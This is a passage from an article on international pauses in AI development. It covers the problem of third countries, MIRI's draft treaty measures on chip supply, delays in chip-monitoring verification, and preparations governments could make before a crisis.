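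A third country could continue while the United States and China stopped. Scher and colleagues expect that the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. A pause of a few months could therefore begin with only two countries, while a longer one would need more members or a way to hold outsiders back. Under MIRI's draft, members would normally deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them, which might work because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. If this failed, the draft allows for sanctions and, ultimately, action to disrupt another country's project, which could start the kind of conflict the agreement is meant to prevent. Worries about third countries can also break up an agreement between two. When the United States left its missile defence treaty with Russia in 2002, President George W. Bush cited possible attacks by terrorists and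 "rogue" states.

Finally, the crisis might unfold before the preparations are complete. After Chernobyl, governments could build on existing guidelines, but most methods for checking AI agreements still need years of work. About a year after Scher and Thiergart published their estimates, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on building monitoring devices into chips and thought the devices would need another two to five years.

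But governments could prepare the simpler measures before any incident. They could list their largest training sites, decide which ones to switch off first, choose inspectors acceptable to both sides and agree on the wording of a 30-day offer. None of this would commit either country to a pause. If the hospital incident happened the following week, they would still have to decide whether to trust each other, but they could begin a pause within days instead of spending months working out how to check one.
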